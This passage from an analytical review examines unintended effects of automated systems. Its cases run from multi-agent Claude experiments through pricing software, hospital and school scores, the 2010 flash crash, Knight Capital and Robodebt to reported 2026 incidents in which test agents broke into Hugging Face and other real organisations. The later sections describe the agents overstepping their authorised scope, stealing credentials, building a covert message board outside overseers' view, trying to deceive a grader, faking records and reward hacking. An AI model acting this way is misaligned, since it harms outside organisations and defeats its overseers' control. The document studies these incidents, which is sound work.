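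One possible remedy is to rotate the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that another learner benefits from any change. This worked well in both simple tests but failed in the news service. Capability mattered somewhat in the news service, since only recommenders with accuracy above 60 percent showed the additional shift. In the simple tests, the selection method mattered much more.

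Language models can receive feedback from the world without further training or selection, because the results of their earlier actions can become part of the next prompt. Their behaviour can therefore change even after a developer has tested them and frozen their parameters. When this feedback leads a model to raise its measured target while causing harmful side effects, researchers call it in-context reward hacking. Fish and colleagues' pricing agents come close to this. Their parameters never changed, but they saw what each price had earned and adjusted the next one, at the expense of customers. They didn't defeat the purpose of the target, though, because their owners wanted profit.

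### Groups of agents

When several agents work together, each is part of the others' surroundings. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams running the same model. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, mainly tested the company's Claude models.

Ten of their twelve tasks asked for a consultant's proposal, and each drew on a case in which an American federal agency had taken action against a company. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending. The agents in the team had roles such as research director or cost analyst and emailed each other. The single agent received the list of roles and had to simulate the discussion by itself.

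The other two tasks involved writing software. One program recommended news and could get more views by promoting misinformation. The second decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

Teams running Claude Opus 4.1 did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics. Another language model scored the ethics of proposals from 0 to 1, based on their agreement with the principles Anthropic publishes for Claude. A sample of the teams' proposals averaged 0.42, and the single agents' averaged 0.85. Human raters, who were not ethics experts, gave averages of 0.38 and 0.72, a smaller gap. Single agents also refused more tasks, and refusals received perfect ethics scores, but this accounted for only about a fifth of the gap.

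The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and an agent that only had to project revenue had little reason to consider whom the plan might hurt. Second, when some agents objected, their colleagues ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. In one software run, an agent proposed a method that would promote as much misinformation as possible. The colleague who had to review it had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal without comment.

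These teams changed the institution they worked in, on a small scale, when they excluded objectors. Shen and colleagues had set each agent's role and whom it could contact, and the agents had no procedure for voting on or amending those rules. But the agents chose whom to email, and those choices changed who had a say in the final proposal. Nobody had told them to exclude objectors, and the formal structure looked the same afterwards.

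Since the model was the same in both conditions, its capability can't explain the difference between teams and single agents. But the model still mattered, as Shen and colleagues found when they repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Opus 4.5. The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's:

| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
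|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommender | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

With the newer model, Opus 4.5, both the ethics gap and the teams' business advantage almost disappeared in two of the three settings. In the news task, the model behaved more cautiously both alone and in teams, but the gap between single agents and teams remained.

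OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini showed no consistent gap, though neither is a good test. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

Großmann cites the experiment as evidence for his view that well-behaved individual systems can form a badly behaved group. The results for Opus 4.1 support this view, but those for Opus 4.5 suggest that the problem can shrink a great deal without any change to how the group works. A developer can't predict from tests of a single agent which of the two results a team will produce.

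## Field studies and official inquiries into simpler algorithms

If unintended change comes mainly from access and authority, programs far simpler than a language model should already have caused a lot of it. Economists, doctors and public inquiries have examined several such programs in use at real institutions.

### Petrol prices in Germany

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a government unit, which passes the prices on to websites and navigation systems so that drivers can find cheap fuel. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these records for 2016 to 2018 to find out what happened when pricing software became widely available in 2017.

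No public record shows which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from prices. Because sellers of the software promise fast and frequent reactions to the market, the researchers measured how often each station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. For each measure, they found the week with the sharpest change, or break. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 percent of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017.

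Stations that adopted the software may have differed from others in ways that also affect prices. For example, an ambitious new manager might buy the software and raise margins by other means in the same month. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a head office's decision shouldn't depend on who manages one station. This method fails if head offices that promoted the software changed their pricing policy at the same time. As a check, the researchers instead predicted adoption from the quality of local broadband, which the software needs, and got similar but somewhat larger estimates.

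On average, adopting the software raised a station's margin, the gap between its retail and wholesale prices, by 0.8 cents a litre, or about 9 percent. Stations with no competitor in their postcode had no significant increase, and their highest prices fell. If the software had raised margins by forecasting demand better, these stations should have gained too, so the increase probably came from weaker competition.

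Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that in postcodes with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted algorithmic pricing. Where both did, margins were 3.2 cents a litre, or 38 percent, higher than where neither did. Prices were 4 cents a litre higher, which adds €2 to the cost of 50 litres. In areas with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted. The pattern is more certain than the size of the increase in margins, which an earlier version of the paper put at 28 percent.

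Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. A station in such a market also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price, while its response to price increases did not change comparably. This looks more like retaliation than the behaviour of the simulated programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined, which cut their prices after a rival's increases as well as after its cuts. Assad and colleagues suggest that the software learned that undercutting is unprofitable.

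The study by Assad and colleagues is better evidence that the software changed the market than that it learned how to do so. A station that changed its price every ten minutes would make only about 53,000 changes in a year. The simulated programs of Calvano and colleagues needed far more than that to settle, though their prices began to rise sooner. The German software may have used a quicker method, or managers may have adjusted its settings as they saw the results. Assad and colleagues also cite a model by Brown and MacKay in which competition between pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion.

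The owners presumably wanted more profit, but Assad and colleagues know of no direct evidence that any owner behaved anticompetitively. No owner could have produced this result alone, because it depended on what the competitor had bought.

### Hospital scores that alter later records

A doctor or nurse usually decides how to act on a risk score, but the score can still distort the records that engineers use to train the next model. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant a 9 percent chance, so the patient doesn't get the machine and dies. By 2025, such decisions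 have lowered survival in this group further, and the retrained model predicts 0 percent. If the machine has improved since then, the hospital won't find out that it could now save some of these patients.

A successful treatment distorts the records in the opposite direction. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40 percent chance of dangerously low blood pressure, and doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 30 percent. The treatment prevents half the cases, so 20 patients develop the condition, and the model seems to have overstated the risk twofold. If the hospital retrains the model on these records without allowing for the treatment, it will predict 20 percent for similar patients. They will fall below the 30 percent line, doctors will leave them untreated, and 40 in every 100 will develop the condition.

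Both examples are hypothetical, but there is some evidence from real hospitals that scores change treatment. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* describes an emergency department where nurses received the model's alerts and decided whether to tell a physician. They passed on about 55 percent of the alerts, and the patients in those cases were more likely to get antibiotics in time.

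Some hospitals also report fewer deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a 17 percent relative reduction in deaths after a deep-learning model for sepsis was introduced, and an 18.7 percent reduction with another warning system. Neither study was randomised. The second compared patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts they didn't confirm in that time. According to the review, staff may respond faster to people who are obviously ill, or on a well-staffed shift.

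There is less evidence on whether the changed treatment makes a model look worse. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, another review, found only three studies that reported a model's accuracy after it went into use. Accuracy improved in one and fell markedly in the other two. It could fall because doctors prevented the predicted illness, or because the model fit the hospital's patients poorly.

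A hospital can separate these explanations by withholding the intervention from some patients at random. The control group in such a trial shows how accurate the predictions are when nobody acts on them. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that looking at patients whom doctors left untreated isn't enough, because doctors don't choose those patients at random.

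Such a comparison is harder to arrange once a whole country uses a score. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* presents a new version of Scotland's score for the risk of emergency hospital admission, based on the records of about 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018. Scotland had already deployed earlier versions. If doctors acted on one of them in those years, the new score was trained partly on data that reflected the old score's effects.

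### A school prediction with little visible effect

Wisconsin ran its Dropout Early Warning System from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The system used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled each pupil low, moderate or high risk, and school staff could look up the results on a website.

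*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the predictions for about 215,000 pupils. The labels sorted pupils well. Nearly 97 percent of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70 percent of those labelled high-risk.

As in hospitals, a warning that works should make its own prediction less accurate. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to test whether this happened, comparing pupils just above and just below the cut-off between labels. A pupil was labelled high-risk if the predicted chance of graduating, plus an error margin of about 0.03, was below 0.785. Pupils close to the cut-off were almost identical apart from their labels, so any jump in graduation rates there would probably be an effect of the label.

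| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Pupils near the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 | 2,746 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 | 1,888 |

An increase of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. But both intervals include zero, so the data are consistent with either a substantial benefit or none. The study still counts against the idea that a prediction always changes what it predicts, because about two-thirds of districts regularly used the system and years of state-wide records don't show a clear effect.

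Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere had also found little effect. In one trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades didn't change. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

In the notation of performative prediction, ε may be close to zero in Wisconsin. The education department recommended that schools prioritise high-risk pupils but didn't require it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds that schools had no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and that nobody systematically recorded what they did. Counsellors also need resources, such as tutors, to help the pupils identified as high-risk.

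The scores may also have added little to what schools could have learned by simpler means. A tenth of Wisconsin's dropouts came from five schools, and Perdomo and colleagues calculate that choosing pupils by their school and district alone would have targeted help at least as effectively. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news outlet, that this would be a "much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". *Prediction without intervention* makes a similar complaint about medicine, arguing that fifteen years of models for predicting missed appointments have not solved the problem.

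The comparison at the cut-off covers only pupils near the line, so it would miss an effect on those with very low scores. It also measures only graduation, and a label may have other effects. One former pupil said in The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that the system made students of colour "feel like they're separated".

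Paying closer attention to the scores would not necessarily have been fairer either. Among pupils whose real chance of graduating was 80 percent, white pupils had a score of about 0.35 and other pupils about 0.6. A school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would have put white pupils ahead of others at equal risk. Perdomo and colleagues couldn't tell whether this had widened the gap in graduation rates, which the system was partly meant to reduce.

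### The stock-market crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, a trading program acted on the market with no human intermediary. American share indices, already down more than 4 percent, fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Many of the nearly 8,000 shares and funds on the market that day had similar falls, some of 10 or 15 percent. Staff at two federal regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The blog Can Turtles Fly reprinted its summary in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

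At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Practical Stock Investing's *Causes of the May 6th "flash crash"* values them at about $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader chose to use an algorithm over selling them as a block, handing the order to a broker or managing the sale personally. The Trade's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports that the algorithm was programmed to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to time or price".

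The only information this program took in from its surroundings was the trading volume, and a high volume doesn't always mean many willing buyers. If nervous traders buy contracts and quickly resell them, the volume rises although nobody wants to keep the contracts. The program then sells more, which makes the traders more nervous.

The program sold about 35,000 contracts in less than 14 minutes, or at least 2,500 a minute. If it kept to its target of 9 percent of trading volume, that volume was about 28,000 contracts a minute. The same company had made a similar sale within the previous year, using some manual trading and an algorithm that also considered price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took five hours to sell, an average of 250 a minute.

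The two sales can be compared because the seller and its access to the market were the same. The market may have been calmer during the first sale, so the choice of algorithm may not explain the whole difference. But a program with slightly more information about the market, including the price, sold ten times more slowly. A more capable program would probably have caused less unintended change here.

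Prices recovered within minutes, so investors who kept their shares lost little, but anyone who sold near the bottom lost money unless an exchange cancelled the trade. The final findings on what had happened came almost five months later, on 30 September, according to the CFTC's list of reports, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. By then the SEC had introduced new rules on circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp price movement.

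### Knight Capital's forgotten code

Two years later, a program caused damage because it had stopped receiving one piece of information. Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in American listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took customers' orders and split them into smaller ones, which it sent to the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs what went wrong on 1 August 2012. (Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.)

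SMARS still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg kept sending small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012 Knight replaced Power Peg with new code and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When orders with the flag arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system recorded the customers' orders as complete, but SMARS never received that information.

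In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight made more than half of all trades, so some other investors paid more or received less than they otherwise would have, and others did better.

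Knight's staff had a chance to stop this before it started. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but these weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't generally read them. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the orders. While trying to fix the problem, they made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

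Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to the markets. The outcome was clearly unintended, since Knight had planned to delete Power Peg.

### Robodebt

The program at the centre of Australia's Robodebt scheme was close to a simple processor, unlike Knight's router, which dealt with a changing market. The welfare department took people's annual incomes from the tax office, averaged them over the year, and used the averages to decide whether it had overpaid them in benefits.

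Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job, and receives $500 in benefits every fortnight for the second half. Averaging spreads the income over 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned $1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. If an income of $1,000 cancels the benefit completely, the program calculates a debt of $6,500, although the person owes nothing. As in the urn model of policing, every input was correct. Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady.

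The scheme sent debt notices based on this calculation. By the end of 2016, it had grown from a limited release to more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law journal LSJ. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

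The government was slow to correct the fault even though it was known. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued despite many tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging and inquiries by several oversight bodies. In 2020 the government settled a class action, reduced the debts that relied on averaging to zero, and apologised. The Commission reported in July 2023. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), the Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act.

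The government had expected the scheme to save money, but the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, citing the Commission, puts its net cost to the government at A$565 million. Although that loss was unintended, officials chose averaging deliberately, and after the first tribunal decisions they could have foreseen that the scheme would produce more false debts. In her preface, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology".

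Wiener's worry that machines act too fast for people to interrupt them fits Knight, which lost its money in less than an hour, but not Robodebt, which people had more than four years to stop. One likely reason for the difference is that Knight bore its own losses, while Robodebt's errors fell on benefit recipients. Knight's account filled with unwanted shares, so its managers noticed within minutes that something was wrong. To the department running Robodebt, each false debt looked like money it was owed.

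### Simple programs and programs that search

Robodebt's core calculation was an average, and its result led to a demand for money. Wisconsin's predictor combined many decision trees and more than 40 facts about each pupil, yet its effect is hard to detect, and its result led to an entry on a website that staff could ignore. The important difference was authority, as the rival explanation predicts. A simple processor can change its surroundings in unintended ways if people give it enough authority, so the contrast between embedded systems and simple processors holds at most for programs whose output nobody acts on.

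The comparison is rough because debts and schooling differ in many other ways. Inquiries are held after disasters, so these cases can't show how often simple programs cause them.

These cases are weaker support for the idea that prediction becomes harder, because in each one the relevant behaviour followed from code or instructions that people already had. At Knight, a second technician could have found the missing code by checking the eighth server. Anyone who tried Robodebt's formula on someone who had worked half the year would have seen the false debt. The 2010 crash was harder to foresee because it also depended on how other traders reacted, but the danger of a large sale that ignored the price was plain from the program's settings.

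None of the programs in the three inquiries looked for new channels or new means on its own. The selling program didn't move to another market when prices collapsed, and Knight's router couldn't reconnect itself once staff cut it off. Robodebt couldn't search for other records to support the debts after the government abandoned averaging. The German petrol software comes closest to an exception if it learned to discourage undercutting, but it could still only change prices.

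This made the programs easier to control once people decided to act. Deleting Power Peg permanently removes the problem, and a welfare department can stop producing debts based on averages by no longer averaging incomes. A repair might not stop the tax agent for long, because the agent could look for a new threshold or another source of information among its tools.

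## Incident reports on AI agents with live access

The trading and welfare programs in the official inquiries could act only through connections that people had built for one purpose. An agent based on a language model can often choose among tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) classifies 177,000 such tools from MCP servers, which are small programs that use a common standard to connect agents to data sources, other software or a web browser.

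The study sorts tools by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act, and tracks how the mix changes over time. A tool that reads a calendar is for perception, and one that cancels an appointment is for action. The study also separates narrow tools, such as one that performs a single operation in a single program, from general ones, such as browser control, whose uses a developer can't list in advance.

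Counts like these describe the access that developers offer. They can't show how agents used that access, or whether they reached anything nobody had listed. In July 2026, two AI companies and a government institute each discovered that agents being tested had acted against real organisations outside the test.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data sets, were taking a test called ExploitGym. OpenAI described the test in an August 2026 technical report on the incident. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent is given a flaw in a program and must exploit it to retrieve a piece of secret data, called the flag. The instructions prohibited retrieving the flag any other way. OpenAI was testing the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar scale that it had trained for persistence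 and teamwork and didn't intend to release. It had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

Each agent worked in an isolated area of a server, with no open internet connection and no channel to other agents. All the agents could install software from the same internal package store. From 8 July they used the store to exchange messages and reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed.

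Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached the live product. In the process, they used an account belonging to a customer of another company and an application that someone else had left open on a cloud service.

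Hugging Face detected the attack on its own. When it published a disclosure on 16 July, it had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network. A day later OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

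The behaviour had begun more than two months earlier. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a protein database that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI's report allows a rough reconstruction of what followed:

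| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | One team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | Traced an alert to ExploitGym, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
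| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Noticed nothing until 19 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, and says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board or see what it meant at the time. OpenAI had some of the information in time, but as with the unread emails at Knight Capital, it didn't reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the test. This differs from the case of Wiener's operator, who fails because information arrives too late.

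### What the agents wrote as they worked

The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts include each agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes to itself before it acts. This text may not reveal everything that influences a model's choices, but it is probably more candid than the rest of the transcripts, because the agents showed no interest in disguising it even while they were trying to tamper with the record of their actions.

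OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Among agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined.

Many of these agents had a task that nobody could solve. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the named flaws can't be exploited in the way the task requires. OpenAI counts 198 tasks, or 22 percent, that no model has solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

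Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they held back from using this method. They had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't included that check, so according to METR the agents could have had perfect scores by handing in the flags. They spent the next days trying to deceive a scorer that didn't exist, so agents can evidently cause a great deal of change even when they are wrong about their surroundings.

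METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. The two accounts may be closer than they sound. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. When METR had each agent's main motive classified, the scorer was the main interest for about 60 percent and solutions or earlier attempts for 30 percent, but its investigators had no time to check the classification carefully.

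Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", one wrote. Another acknowledged the same limit but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it might email a researcher to request access to a data set. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first complied. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

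The agents also made rules for themselves. They assigned owners to pieces of work and let one another halt work or veto a plan. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 of them published keys for digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages. Some gave up any chance of completing their own task to run a risky experiment for the others. In Shen and colleagues' simulated companies, the researchers decided who did what and who could write to whom. Here the agents decided these things themselves, so the board is the closest thing in this evidence to an institution built by AI agents. The arrangement didn't always work well. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead.

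METR's evidence has some unusual weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though agents running that model made up about 5 percent of the participants. The model made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that agents had faked, in small tests as far as METR could tell. OpenAI could also remove confidential details before publication. METR reports that, except where noted, these removals took out nothing important to its conclusions, but admits that some of its editorial choices reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

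### Three organisations and an open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations, three in total.

In each case, the agents had to break into a fictional company's network and find a flag. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation without internet access. But they did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The agents used basic techniques on poorly protected systems and didn't need to break out of the test environment.

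In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on the public registry that Python programmers use. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. It had no prior information that the company existed. Early on, the model had noted that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then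 dismissed this concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It treated that date as proof that the environment was staged, presumably because its training data ended earlier.

During an exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one company's application. Later in the run, it noticed that the application was unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the application was real, and stopped.

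The earliest of these runs dates from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found the three incidents the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. Without the news from OpenAI, these cases might still be unknown, so the number of published incidents depends heavily on who looks for them.

### The UK institute's 122 runs

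The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident between 25 and 28 July. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to learn what they could do if misused.

In 10 of the 122 runs of AISI's cybersecurity test, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed and did no known harm, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and began to investigate within an hour, Cyber Daily reports. According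 to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI found signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and hadn't expected anything so severe.

Ten runs out of 122 is about 8 percent, but if AISI repeated the test under identical conditions, chance alone could easily produce a figure anywhere between about 4 and 15 percent. A bigger problem is that we can't use the figure to estimate how often agents would do the same in ordinary use, because these agents had a task that called for hacking and worked without some of their usual safeguards. Out-Law also reports that AISI's list of possible causes includes the lack of explicit instructions about what the agents mustn't do online.

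The figure also combines actions by several models, and one model took most of them. The runs were repeated attempts at only two challenges, so a third challenge might have produced none of this behaviour or much more of it.

Anthropic's review counted only runs in which a model got into a real system, and found six in 141,006, or one in 23,500. That rate appears far lower than AISI's, but AISI counted attempts, all of which failed, so its total by Anthropic's standard would apparently be zero. A company can't use either number to predict how often an agent that handles its invoices will do something similar.

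### Faulty tests and trained habits

Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and instructions.) In Anthropic's view, the models did what the exercise asked, but with a false belief about where they were. That explanation fits the research model, which stopped when it discovered the truth, better than it fits Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that it was attacking a real company. Anthropic also says Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed. The newest of the three models behaved best, but the tasks differed, and Anthropic rightly warns against reading much into three incidents.

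OpenAI puts more of the blame on the models. In its summary of the incident, it describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", although the full report adds that this happened in an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Neither company attributes the incident to malice. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was exploring what it could do.

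Großmann's warning about labels applies here, because he cites METR's description of the break-in as a "misalignment incident". The three cases differ when judged by aims set beforehand. ExploitGym's instructions restricted agents to one flaw in one program, so the attack on Hugging Face was clearly outside them. Anthropic's prompt didn't limit where the models could look for the flag, but its statement that there was no internet access shows that nobody meant them to touch real companies. AISI gave its agents internet access without stating the prohibitions, though we can safely infer that it didn't want them to target members of the public.

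After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that its customers get. This result is preliminary and comes from the company that sells the product, but it suggests that how people set up a model can greatly affect how dangerous it is.

The models' habits mattered too, and OpenAI traces some of them to training. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time stamp, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs. If that is right, "faulty tests" and "misaligned models" are compatible explanations, because faulty training tasks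 rewarded the habits that later appeared in the test. This is also a small version of the slower loop that Liu and colleagues warned about, in which training reinforces exploits that have worked.

No outsider has confirmed this part of the story. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR believes a full investigation should cover this question.

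### Channels that nobody had assigned

OpenAI had given its agents a package store for installing software, which they turned into a message board and a route to the internet. They then acquired other people's credentials, which gave them the access of legitimate users on Hugging Face. None of the simpler programs had done this. A list of the agents' tools would have shown only the package store. At Anthropic, the agents used a connection that was already open, although nobody had meant to provide it, and at AISI they misused one that the institute had supplied.

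It is unclear how much these incidents depended on the agents' intelligence. Anthropic's cases needed little technical skill, since a simple script can also get past weak passwords. The break-in at Hugging Face needed more, including the discovery of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about. OpenAI also reports that agents with a larger reasoning allowance were more likely to join the message board. But a larger allowance also gives an agent more time, and with tens of thousands of agents at work, only one had to find each opening. About 95 percent of the participants ran on the research model, but the published figures don't show how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched, so we can't tell from this how much the model mattered.

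Layzell's circuits had also acquired a channel that nobody gave them, through random variation and selection by score. But a circuit that picked up radio signals had no way to communicate the method to another circuit. By contrast, when one of OpenAI's agents found working credentials on 10 July, it posted them on the board, and by the following day hundreds of agents were taking part in the attack.

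Outside the tests, the agents changed only computer systems and private data at a handful of companies. None of them altered a law or a public body, and their rules for one another applied only to the message board. The incidents are therefore direct evidence that agents can extend their own access, but provide little evidence of what agents would do with a tax code or a court's filing portal.

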